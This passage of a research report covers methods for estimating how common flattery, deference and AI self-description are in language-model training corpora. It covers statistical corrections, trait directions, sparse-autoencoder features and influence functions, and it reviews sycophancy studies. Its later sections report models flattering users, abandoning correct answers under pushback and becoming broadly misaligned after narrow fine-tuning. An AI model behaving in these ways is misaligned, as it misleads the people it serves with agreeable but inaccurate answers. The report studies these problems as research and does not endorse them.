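An analyst who already has labels for a random sample of the corpus can still use the tags to improve the estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the flagged share in the whole corpus and subtract the tagger's average error in the labeled sample:

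estimate = flagged share of corpus − (flagged share of sample − flattering share of sample)

Suppose the tagger flags 5.85% of the corpus. In a random sample of 1,000 documents, it flags 62 and people find flattery in 10. The tagger overcounts by 5.2 percentage points in the sample, and subtracting that from 5.85% gives an estimate of 0.65%.

This method doesn't require an accurate tagger, or any knowledge of its recall or false-positive rate. It does require the labeled documents to be a random sample of the same population, and the tagger to have learned from other data. The 95% interval is

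estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of errors / labeled documents + variance of tags / tagged documents)

where an error is the tag minus the human label for the same document. With a large corpus, the second term almost disappears. The interval is then narrower than one from hand labels alone only if the errors vary less than the labels do.

When a trait is rare, these methods often give estimates that vary more than those from hand labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for several of them. For a prevalence of 1%, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, prediction-powered inference has nearly five times the variance of hand labels alone, because the tagger's false alarms outnumber the flattering documents. The Rogan–Gladen correction has almost seven times the variance of hand labels alone.

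*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by giving the tags an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = flattering share of sample + λ × (flagged share of corpus − flagged share of sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the tags. In the example, the tagger flagged slightly more of the sample (6.2%) than of the corpus (5.85%), so the sample may also contain slightly more flattery than the corpus. The original method subtracts the whole difference from the hand-labeled figure of 1.0%. The best λ for this tagger is about 0.15, and subtracting only that fraction of the difference gives an estimate of 0.95%.

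With the best weight and a very large corpus, the tags reduce the variance by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between tags and human labels. For this tagger the reduction is 13%, so 1,000 labels give about the same precision as 1,150 would without the tags. For the more precise tagger in the two-phase example, the reduction is 36%. Dividing the 1,000 labels well between its flagged and unflagged documents reduces the variance by 54%, so the tags are more useful for deciding what to label than for adjusting the estimate afterwards. Liu and colleagues found that after sampling from ten score bands, the best fixed adjustment of this kind reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. They also point out that the weight is hard to estimate from few labels, and a sample with ten flattering documents provides very little information about it.

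Prediction-powered inference gives a biased estimate if the labeled documents come from a collection whose prevalence differs from the corpus's. Test sets for flattery usually contain far more of it than a web corpus does, because the analyst wants enough examples to measure recall. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays unbiased if the tagger's recall and false-positive rate are the same in the test set and the corpus. Prediction-powered inference or two-phase sampling is therefore usually the better choice when the analyst has a labeled random sample of the corpus, and the Rogan–Gladen correction is the fallback when the labels come from elsewhere.

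### Correcting labels by their chance of selection

The labeled documents don't have to be equally likely to enter the sample, as long as the analyst knows the probability for each one. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, use these probabilities in a method called design-based supervised learning. For each document that people labeled, they calculate

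corrected label = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / probability of selection

Documents that nobody read keep their predicted labels, and the average label over the corpus is the estimated prevalence. Suppose an unflagged document has a predicted label of 0.01 and a 1 in 1,980 chance of being selected, and people who read it find that it is flattering. Its corrected label is 0.01 + 0.99 × 1,980, or about 1,960. The label is far above 1 because it also represents similar documents that nobody read, so it makes no sense as a label for that document alone.

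This estimate remains valid, at least with large samples, even when the LLM's labels are badly biased. More accurate LLM labels improve only its precision. The corrected labels can also account for unequal sampling and be used in later analyses, such as a regression of flattery on website type. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals from a regression using uncorrected labels contained the true value only 40% of the time, even though the labels were 90% accurate.

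Every document must have some chance of being selected for labeling. If an analyst labels only flagged documents, no formula can estimate how many relevant documents the tags missed. Examples found by browsing search results have no known probability of selection, so they shouldn't count toward the prevalence estimate.

### Documents from the same website

Pages from one website often share an author, a template or a set of regular commenters, so ten of them may provide little more information than one. Ordinary confidence intervals work if the analyst draws individual documents at random from the whole corpus and only wants the prevalence in that corpus. They are too narrow if the analyst samples whole websites, labels many passages from each book, or wants the result to apply to other crawls of the web.

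Suppose an analyst samples 50 websites and labels ten pages from each. If the correlation between labels from the same site is 0.2, the variance of the estimated frequency is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8 times what it would be for 500 independent pages. The 500 labels therefore give about as much precision as 180 independent ones.

A cluster bootstrap accounts for this by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one to estimate how often comments by different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. Each round drew 82 papers at random from the original 82, allowing repeats, and calculated the share of comment pairs that were similar. It also redrew the classifier's error rates to reflect their uncertainty and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction. The middle 95% of the results from 10,000 rounds formed the interval. For a web corpus, the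 analyst would resample websites instead of papers. The bootstrap works poorly if the labelers found no flattery among the unflagged documents, because every resample will then contain none either, and the estimate for that group will seem to have no uncertainty.

### Error rates that differ between sources

Using the same error rates for every source can reverse a comparison. Suppose that 3% of forum posts and 1% of old letters are flattering, and that a tagger has 90% recall on both. Its false-positive rate is 4% on the posts but 7% on the letters, because it mistakes polite closings for flattery. It flags 6.6% of the posts and 7.8% of the letters. An analyst who corrects both with an average false-positive rate of 5.5% will estimate that 1.3% of the posts and 2.8% of the letters are flattering, even though the true rate is three times as high in the posts.

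Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in a comparison of two language models' accuracy on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. For one of the judges, recall exceeded the false-positive rate by 38 points on Qwen's answers but by only 9 on Gemma's. With one set of error rates for both models, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Using separate error rates avoided the false certainty but widened the interval to between about 64 points behind and 53 ahead. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, at about 15 points.

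Fiedler recommends measuring error rates separately for each group and reporting the difference between groups in recall minus false-positive rate, with an interval. The groups shouldn't share error rates if that interval excludes zero, and sharing may be unsafe even if it includes zero. In his comparison on mathematics questions, the intervals included zero and the models were almost equally accurate, but correcting with shared error rates still showed a clear lead for Qwen.

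### Disagreement among human labelers

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues say they assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. When a trait is rare, even very careful labelers can cause a large error. If people wrongly mark 0.4% of ordinary documents as flattering, 500 unflagged documents will produce about two positives even if none contains flattery. Those mistakes would account for all 3,960 documents that the two-phase example added for the unflagged group.

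Each positive from the unflagged sample strongly affects the estimate, so a second labeler should check all of them. Checking positives alone can only lower the estimate, so the second labeler should also read some of the negatives without knowing the first labeler's answers.

When labelers can't classify some documents, the estimate should be a range. Suppose the labelers had marked five more of the unflagged documents as "cannot tell". Counting these five as not flattering gives an estimate of 3,960 flattering documents in the unflagged group, and counting them as flattering gives 13,860. Labeling more documents wouldn't narrow this range, though a clearer codebook might. Another option is to calculate prevalence separately from each labeler's answers and report both figures.

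### Weighting to the training mix

To estimate prevalence in a model's training data rather than in the published pool, the analyst multiplies each document's weight by the number of times the document appears in training, and also by its length if prevalence is measured in tokens.

The earlier Dolma 3 example shows how much this can matter. The developers discard the lowest-scoring 40% of a topic's text and include the top 5% seven times. Suppose they use the middle 55% once, all documents are equally long, and flattery occurs in 2% of the discarded documents, 0.5% of the middle ones and 1% of the top ones. Flattery then occurs in 1.1% of documents in the pool but 0.7% of those in training. The top documents make up 39% of the training text. A random sample of 1,000 documents from the pool would include only about 50 of them, along with about 400 documents that are never used in training.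 Sampling documents in proportion to how often they appear in training would make much better use of the labels.

Social media companies also have to choose between counting posts and counting views. According to Wei and colleagues, Facebook estimates the prevalence of banned content from a sample of what people saw, so a widely viewed post presumably counts for more.

Weighting can be combined with the Rogan–Gladen correction, but Edwards and colleagues point out that the order of the two steps is safe only if the tagger's errors don't depend on the variables that determine the weights. If they do, the analyst needs separate error rates for each level of those variables. Quality scores could easily violate this condition. If high-scoring pages read like a helpful assistant's answers, a tagger trained on chatbot replies may produce more false positives on those pages, which are the ones developers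 repeat.

### Reporting a prevalence

A reported prevalence should come with enough detail for someone else to recalculate it. Readers need the definition, the unit, the corpus version, any weights, and the tagger and its threshold. They also need to know how the analyst selected documents for labeling and how many in each group expressed the disposition. Following Fiedler's checklist, the report should name the correction method and give the tagger's recall and false-positive rate with intervals, separately for each source in a comparison. It should also say which kinds of uncertainty the main interval covers.

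For the invented corpus, a short report might read as follows:

An estimated 1.0% of documents (95% interval 0.65% to 2.0%) contain at least one passage of flattery, defined as praise addressed to the person praised that aims to please and doesn't depend on the quality of the work. The definition includes fiction and quoted speech. The tagger flagged 10,000 of 1,000,000 documents. Two people independently labeled 500 random documents from the flagged group and 500 from the rest, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They found flattery in 300 of the flagged documents and 2 of the others. The tagger flagged an estimated 60% (30% to 93%) of all documents that contain flattery. The intervals account for the random choice of documents but not for labeling mistakes. Each document counts once, however often it appears in training.

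## Can a model's own activations and gradients find the relevant documents?

The numbers a language model computes while processing a document may show whether the document contains flattery, even if nobody prompts the model for a label. Researchers use activations, which are the lists of numbers each layer produces for every token, and gradients, which show how training on the document would change the model's parameters. They can use either to rank documents by their relation to a trait without a list of phrases to search for.

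### Trait directions and projection scores

To find a trait in activations, a researcher first needs a trait direction. This is the model's mean activation on responses that show the trait minus its mean activation on responses that don't. The subtraction cancels much of what the two sets share, such as their subject matter.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues built directions for four traits in the OLMo-3-7B model, adapting a procedure from *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others, 2025). For the trait "evil", one prompt described a character who intends to cause harm, and another described a harmless character. The model then wrote what the character would do in situations such as finding a neighbor's wallet. A judge model scored each text for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers averaged the activations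 of the texts that passed both tests. They checked the resulting direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations as it writes. This made the model's text more evil.

To score a document, the researcher averages the model's activations over all the document's tokens and projects the average onto the direction by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but in an example with two, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and an average activation of (2, 1) give a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

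Averaging makes short expressions hard to find in long documents. Suppose the 50 flattering tokens in Ana's 500-token thread score 2 each and the rest score 0. The thread then averages 0.2, but a 10,000-token page with the same compliments averages only 0.01.

*Persona Vectors* uses a different score to screen training data. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula:

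projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the trait direction, x is a prompt, y is the response in the training data, y′ is the response the model would write, and a gives the activation for a prompt and response. If a flattering response scores 3 and the model's own response scores 2.8, the difference is only 0.2, because the model already flatters in that situation. If a milder response scores 1.5 and the model's own response scores 0, the difference is 1.5. The projection difference estimates how far training on the response would push the model toward the trait, so it is a poor measure of how much flattery the data contains.

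Kowal and colleagues compared this score with the simple projection v · a(x, y) by using both to filter fine-tuning data. On the English part of OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations, training on everything raised a model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that the simple projection ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score. In another test, they mixed harmful examples with harmless ones. The simple projection sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were wrong solutions to math problems, which presumably don't look evil. These tests show that a projection can often rank worse examples above better ones, but they don't measure what share of the examples express the trait.

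In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) applied a sycophancy direction to samples from every stage of Olmo 3's training data that contains text to score. They extracted the direction from 450 multiple-choice questions in which a user states an opinion and one of two answers agrees with it.

| Stage of Olmo 3 training | Examples | Average score | Share in the top tail |
|---|---|---|---|
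| Pretraining | 3,998 | −0.077 | 0.0% |
| Midtraining | 9,600 | −0.021 | 0.1% |
| Instruction examples | 7,768 | +0.052 | 6.2% |
| Preference data | 1,554 | +0.066 | 5.5% |

Yang and colleagues defined the top tail as the highest-scoring 2.5% of all the samples combined, so 2.5% of the examples would be in it even if none were sycophantic. The last column therefore doesn't measure prevalence. The averages are also relative, since zero is the mean of the combined samples.

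Format may explain part of the gap between pretraining and the later stages. Yang and colleagues scored whole web documents but only the assistant's replies in chat data, and subtracting the same average from every score can't remove a difference between the two formats. Tone may matter too, because the highest-scoring datasets contained many words like "pleased", "glad" and "fun". When they steered Olmo 3 toward sycophancy, a judge rated it only 0.8 points more sycophantic on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 3.4. Steering it away from sycophancy lowered the rating by 11 points.

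The comparison between instruction examples and preference data is more reliable because both consist of chat. Their average scores were similar, but Yang and colleagues estimate that the model was trained on about 17 times as many instruction examples, so they conclude that the instruction examples probably exposed it to more sycophancy. The pretraining sample is too small to rule out a large total, because finding one or no high-scoring documents in 3,998 is compatible with a rate of about 0.1%, which would be millions of documents in Dolma 3.

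### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Researchers must choose a trait before they can find its direction. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from a model's activations and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used this method to study why fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as incorrect car advice, makes it malicious on unrelated subjects. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then compared the model's activations on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 features whose activation had increased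 most, and steered the model with each one. They named the feature with the strongest effect on misalignment "toxic persona".

The passages that activated this feature most were usually toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues took these passages from public datasets, which differ from the data they used to train the autoencoder. So although the passages help explain the feature, they can't show how much of GPT-4o's pretraining corpus is toxic speech.

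The feature also became more active after fine-tuning on data in which only 5% of the examples were bad, a level at which the misalignment tests still detected nothing. A developer can use this measurement, taken after training, as a warning about a dataset, but it doesn't identify or count the bad examples.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) used similar features to search for documents. It sampled one million web pages from Dolma 3 and ranked them by their average activation of 23 features that caused misalignment in four open models. High-ranking pages included stories about villains, fan pages describing fictional characters, and first-person accounts of abuse. Many of these pages describe cruelty or manipulation without expressing it, but a model may need to represent a trait to predict a story about it.

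These rankings can't give a prevalence, for two reasons. Vetter and colleagues sampled the same number of pages from each of 24 topics, so every topic makes up about 4% of the sample, however common it is in Dolma 3. They also treated the top 1,000 pages as representative of a feature. Activation at rank 30,000 was between a third and a fifteenth of that at rank 1,000, so any count would depend heavily on the threshold.

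### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how much the weight of a document in training affects a particular output, such as a flattering reply to Ana. The direct way to find out would be to train the model again without the document, but doing this for every document is impossible. Influence functions approximate the effect from the finished model:

influence of document z on behavior f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

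Here θ denotes the model's parameters, and f could be the logarithm of the probability of the flattering reply. L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns the document a low probability. Its gradient, ∇L, gives the parameter changes that would raise the loss. Training lowers the loss, so the minus sign reverses these changes. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss on the whole corpus curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks changes that would sharply increase that average loss. Multiplying by ∇f converts the change in parameters into a change in the behavior.

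Suppose a model has one parameter, ∇f is 2, H is 4 and ∇L is −0.8. The influence is −2 × ¼ × (−0.8), or 0.4. If the corpus has 1,000 documents, adding one more copy of this document would raise the log-probability of the reply by about 0.4/1,000, or 0.0004. Other documents can have negative influence, so the sum of the influence scores isn't a count of expressions.

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, far too many to compute. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) compares three approximations. GradSim ignores the Hessian and measures how similar the document's compressed gradient is to the output's. TrackStar estimates the curvature from correlations among gradients. K-FAC approximates the Hessian with products of smaller matrices for the model's layers. Researchers also usually score only a sample of the corpus.

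The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets influence as the model's response to giving a sentence slightly more weight, rather than as a prediction of what would happen without that sentence.

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, used influence functions to improve a fine-tuning dataset of about 17,000 worked solutions. Their f was the average log-probability of correct answers to 100 problems that the model had already solved. Hard examples influenced mathematical reasoning the most, while easy programming tasks had the most influence on programming. The team then replaced easy math problems with hard ones and hard programming tasks with easy ones, and retrained the model. Its accuracy rose from 10% to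 20% on a 2024 math competition, a gain of only about three problems out of 30, and from 33.8% to 35.3% on a programming benchmark.

They also estimated the influence of individual sentences by removing each one and recalculating the score. Sentences in which the solver looked for another approach after finding the right answer helped both kinds of reasoning. Counting such sentences with a judge measures how often the habit occurs, whereas these scores estimate how much each instance helps.

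For character traits, Kowal and colleagues replaced f with the model's activation along a trait direction. This let them look for documents that strengthen "evil" in general, instead of documents that make a particular evil sentence more likely. Their method was better than ordinary influence functions at finding the examples that caused misalignment, but they tested it only on fine-tuning data. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on stories about human characters can pick up the characters' traits, and suggests measuring this kind of influence in real pretraining runs as future work.

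Computing time is one obstacle. Kowal and colleagues needed 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples by simple projection and 1,161 seconds by influence functions, excluding the time to approximate the inverse Hessian. At the same speeds on the same hardware, scoring the 1.2 billion web pages in a trillion tokens would take about 2 years by projection and 44 years by influence functions.

### Expressing a trait and teaching it

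A document can express flattery but have almost no effect on a model trained on it. After thousands of copies of the shop's "Thank you for your excellent taste", the model predicts the sentence almost perfectly, so another copy barely changes the model. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for the correct next token is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Its size is 0.8 when p is 0.2 and 0.001 when p is 0.999. A count of expressions includes every copy, and a detector based on activations might flag them all.

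Other documents can teach flattery without expressing it. If people on a forum post only excellent stories and readers sincerely praise them, a model that can't tell good stories from bad ones may learn that praise follows a story. It would then praise Ana's opening whatever its quality. An influence function might rank these threads highly, even though they contain no flattery and a perfect flattery classifier would not flag them.

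Vetter and colleagues selected 1,000 human-written documents from those that most activated a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3, gave each a matching prompt, and fine-tuned the model on them. At most 4.6% of its answers to test questions were misaligned, and in that run 32% were incoherent. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote from such documents raised the misaligned share to 10.4%, with less than 10% incoherent, compared with 4.0% misaligned for similar pairs based on random documents. The villainous content therefore had some effect, but fine-tuning on the original documents was a poor way to teach the behavior. Fine-tuning a finished chatbot on 1,000 web pages may not show what such pages do during pretraining, when the model has no fixed question-and-answer format to disrupt.

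Sindlinger and colleagues provide evidence that text can teach something without expressing it, although they studied grammar and facts rather than dispositions. They trained small models with and without the sentences containing a particular feature, then used influence functions to search for those sentences. For outputs that depended on the removed sentences, they measured what share of the ten most influential sentences contained the feature. The best method reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars" but only 30% for reflexive pronouns. Many of the sentences without the feature were still related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

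The results for facts were less clear. One would expect a model trained on Wikipedia to learn that Paris is the capital of France from sentences that mention both places. Over all the facts tested, only 19% of the top results mentioned both entities, and 66% mentioned just one. Some of the sentences that mentioned one may have helped, since removing the supporting sentences lowered the model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. But 22% of the results were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because the method gives extra weight to very short texts. An influential document that doesn't express a trait may therefore be indirect evidence or an error in the approximation, and the way to tell which is to retrain the model without it.

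Kowal and colleagues found that scores based on trait directions agreed more with one another than gradient-free scores agreed with ordinary influence functions. They concluded that the two families measure different things. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using one kind of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose whichever method supports a claim they already want to make.

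### When the model under study supplies the detector

A study of whether models learn common traits more easily should use one model to measure how common a trait is and a different model to measure how well it was learned. A model that has learned a trait well probably represents it more clearly, so a detector built from its activations will find more of the trait's examples in the corpus.

Suppose flattery and dry humor each occur in 1% of documents. A model has learned flattery well and dry humor badly, and its trait directions detect 80% of the flattering documents but only 20% of the humorous ones. Even without false positives, flattery will seem four times as common as dry humor, at 0.8% of documents against 0.2%. It will then look as if the model learned the more common trait better, although both are equally common.

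Moskvoretskii and colleagues couldn't extract a direction for a trait from OLMo-3 until the model could write coherent text that showed the trait. Directions for some traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, while humor had barely emerged by the end. A researcher who relied on the early model would have had no detector for humor, even if the corpus was full of jokes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the order in which traits emerge depends on how prevalent and how simple they are in the pretraining data. Testing this would require a measure of prevalence that doesn't come from the model's own directions.

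Other scores could create the opposite error by making a well-learned trait look rare. The projection difference is small when the model already behaves like the training example, and gradients shrink when the model already predicts the text.

The remedy is to take the detector from a different model and use it for every model and training stage in the comparison. An earlier version of the same model isn't different enough. Yang and colleagues reached the same conclusions with directions from each model's base and final versions, which shows that their results are stable, but the two versions share most of their training. Even an unrelated model was probably trained on much of the same web text and may also be bad at recognizing dry humor.

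People therefore need to label random samples of documents with high, middle and low scores, separately for each trait. In the example, the researcher would learn from those labels that recall is 80% for one trait and 20% for the other. Dividing 0.8% by 80% and 0.2% by 20% would then give the correct prevalence of 1% for both traits. If there were false positives, the researcher would use the corrections for imperfect classifiers instead.

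## What is known about flattery, deference and AI self-description in open corpora?

No one seems to have published an estimate of how often flattery occurs in an open pretraining corpus. Recent studies of deference test models rather than their training text. Researchers have estimated how much of the web is machine-written, but a machine-written page may not contain any statement by an AI about itself.

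### Flattery

Yang and colleagues came closest to measuring flattery in a corpus. They scored Olmo 3's training data on a sycophancy direction and found almost no high-scoring pretraining documents. They sampled about 1,000 documents from each of four sources: Common Crawl, academic PDFs, mathematical pages and Wikipedia. Web pages supply 76% of the tokens in the training mix but made up only a quarter of this sample, and only the first 1,024 tokens of each document were scored. Even if none of 1,000 pages scored high, the true rate could still be about 0.3%.

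A high score doesn't reliably indicate flattery either. The highest-scoring instruction dataset for Olmo 3 consists of math problems about invented people. In a typical example, a farmer named Mr. Johnson weighs his cattle to check a news report, and the reply explains how to calculate a percentage change. Yang and colleagues also scored Stanford Human Preferences, a collection of replies that people wrote on Reddit. Its average score was lower than that of the chat data for all three model families they studied. This is consistent with people flattering less than chatbots do, but it is weak evidence because the same score ranks math problems so highly.

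In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured a broader trait they call social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of a person's desired self-image. They used GPT-4o to label three forms of it. Validation is emotional support for the person's view, such as "You're right to feel this way". Indirectness is giving vague suggestions instead of clear guidance. Framing is accepting the assumptions in a question without challenging them.

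| Replies | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People answering requests for advice | 22% | 21% | 60% |
| Eleven chatbots answering the same requests | 72% | 84% | 88% |
| Advice in three preference datasets, preferred replies | 38% | 58% | 18% |
| Advice in three preference datasets, rejected replies | 33% | 54% | 19% |
| HH-RLHF, preferred replies | 5% | 47% | 55% |
| HH-RLHF, rejected replies | 4% | 41% | 55% |

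The first row gives a human rate per occasion, because every reply answers someone who asked for advice. It measures validation rather than flattery, since a friend who says "that sounds exhausting" validates without praising anyone. Errors by the judge, which agreed with human labels at least 83% of the time, could also change the figures considerably. If its recall for validation were 85% and its false-positive rate 15%, the corrected rate would be 10% for people and 81% for chatbots. This correction would widen the gap between them but cut the human rate by more than half.

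The other four rows describe preference datasets, which contain pairs of chatbot replies marked to show which was preferred. Developers use them after pretraining to teach a model which replies to favor. Cheng and colleagues found significantly more validation and indirectness in the preferred replies, so training on these datasets probably rewards both. The datasets can't show how often people flatter one another on the web. Even among preference datasets, validation ranges from 4% to 38%, probably because the sample from HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, wasn't limited to requests for advice.

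### The dispute over base models

Some researchers have tried to infer what models learn from a corpus by studying the behavior of base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) gave models a user's biography and opinion, followed by a question with two possible answers. Large base models usually chose the answer that matched the user's opinion. Perez and colleagues suggested this was to be expected because internet text includes conversations between people with similar views, for example on Reddit.

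In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist ran part of this test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy at any size. The model davinci agreed with the user 54% of the time, or 57% with a prompt closer to the original. A neutral model would agree 50% of the time.

Neither result shows how much flattery was in the models' training data. Two gardeners who complain to each other about slugs agree sincerely, without flattering each other. Perez and colleagues didn't count such conversations, and outsiders can't, because neither company has released its corpus. A model could also have been trained on a great deal of flattery and still not flatter the user when answering a multiple-choice question.

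Later studies also disagreed. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found that Google's larger PaLM models agreed more with users' opinions than the smaller ones did, and that instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and replies, increased agreement further. Yang and colleagues tested whether three newer model families agreed with opinions and whether they abandoned correct answers to math or medical questions after a rebuttal.

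| Model | Agrees with user's opinion, base | Agrees, final | Abandons correct answer, base | Abandons, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.7% | 65.9% | 42.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 93.5% | 78.4% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 93.5% | 59.0% | 45.7% |

All three base models already favored the user's opinion, and later training strengthened the tendency. The base models also abandoned correct answers more often than the finished assistants did, but the prompt may explain much of the difference. Yang and colleagues gave the base models a plain transcript in which the words "Revised Answer:" followed the rebuttal. A model that predicts text would probably follow those words with a different answer.

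Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, got the opposite result with a milder objection: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could test this way mostly kept their correct answers, with few exceptions abandoning no more than 20% at any level of certainty. Finished assistants abandoned over half of the answers they were least certain of. When the user's claim came before the question, every base model's answers shifted toward it.

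Yao and colleagues conclude that following a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, whereas giving in to an objection comes from later training. This distinction explains some of the disagreement between studies. Perez and colleagues measured models' agreement with an opinion in the prompt. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) measured how models respond to sustained pressure and found that training them as assistants made them more sycophantic.

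In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied 741 checkpoints, or saved versions, from 30 model lineages. They wrote the assistant's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then compared how often the model reversed it after the user disagreed and after the user made a neutral remark. In most lineages, disagreement caused more reversals than the neutral remark did, even before post-training.

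For Olmo 3 7B, the difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the developers introduced instruction data. This data makes up about 6% of midtraining, or roughly 0.1% of all base training tokens, so it would barely affect a prevalence calculated over all of them. Midtraining also introduced other data, which may have contributed to the rise. Apertus 8B changed little until instruction tuning, even though its pretraining mix included instruction-style text. Still, a recent base model may have learned from chat data that its developers added, so its sycophancy is poor evidence about human conversation.

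Models seem to learn something about sycophancy from text they see before midtraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted a sycophancy direction from Olmo 3 after it had trained on 420 billion tokens, long before midtraining. Adding this direction to the finished assistant's activations raised a judge's sycophancy rating by 8.5 points. Directions from 210, 630 and 840 billion tokens had no statistically significant effect. Even a clear effect wouldn't show that the corpus contains many expressions of sycophancy, because the model could have learned to represent it from descriptions.

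### Deference

Yao and colleagues studied deference in more detail by varying who made the claim. They told models that a professor, a stranger or the user had chosen a particular answer, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for its original answer. Suppose a model considers answer C 20 times as likely as B. C's lead, the natural logarithm of 20, is 3.0. If a claim that someone chose B reduces the lead by 2.0, C is still 2.7 times as likely, so the model's answer stays the same despite a large effect. Finished assistants start with larger leads, so they can change fewer answers than base models even when a claim influences them just as much.

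Yao and colleagues found that every base model gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". They made ten such comparisons for each combination of five model lineages and four datasets. In 196 of the 200 cases, the direction was the same in the base model and the finished model trained from it.

Much of this effect may have nothing to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" does not indicate which answer is right, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Models may simply favor an answer that they have just read. A model could also learn to trust professors from a corpus that contains no deference, since textbooks often quote experts who turn out to be right. An analyst counting deference would need to find passages in which people give up or soften their own position because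 of someone else's standing.

Classifiers for politeness, hedging and agreement could each find part of this behavior in web pages, forum threads or emails.

| Classifier | Part of deference it could find | Similar text without deference |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Respectful wording toward a superior | A firm refusal that opens "With respect" |
| Hedging | An opinion softened to avoid a clash | A scientist's honest uncertainty |
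| Agreement | Taking the other person's side | Two people who agreed from the start |

The indirectness measure in *ELEPHANT* is close to a hedging classifier. It flagged 21% of the human replies to requests for advice, but the writers may have been vague out of uncertainty rather than deference. None of the three classifiers would detect an employee silently dropping an objection after the director speaks.

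A more direct count would use whole exchanges in which someone gives an answer and another person objects without offering a reason. The share of these exchanges in which the first person withdraws the answer would be a human rate to compare with Yao and colleagues' results for "Are you sure?" To separate deference from ordinary self-doubt, the analyst would also need to know the objector's standing. Dolma's Reddit data is unsuitable because its developers split threads into separate posts.

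### AI self-description and machine-written text

A model could learn how an AI talks about itself from first-person chatbot replies, fiction with a machine as a speaker, and human writing about AI. Existing figures don't separate these sources well. For example, the keyword list that flagged 9.30% of Tice and colleagues' pretraining data covers both journalism and science fiction. Marker-phrase counts are more specific to chatbots. Šekrst found almost no chatbot denials of consciousness, but the corpora searched mostly predate ChatGPT, so a newer one could contain many more.

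*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much web text is machine-written. Visokay and colleagues ran two AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimated the false-positive rate partly from detections on pages from before 2022, which they assumed contained very little AI text, and estimated recall from labeled test texts. They let these error rates vary with features such as language and used them to correct the flagged share. They then weighted the results to represent all Common Crawl pages with at least 500 characters of main text.

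An estimated 24% of these pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% interval: 22.9% to 24.4%). The share was lower on .gov and .edu sites than on .com sites, and lower in other languages than in English. It was 11.6% on sites with the most important incoming links and 27.5% on sites with the least important ones. A developer who favors well-linked sites would therefore probably collect less AI text.

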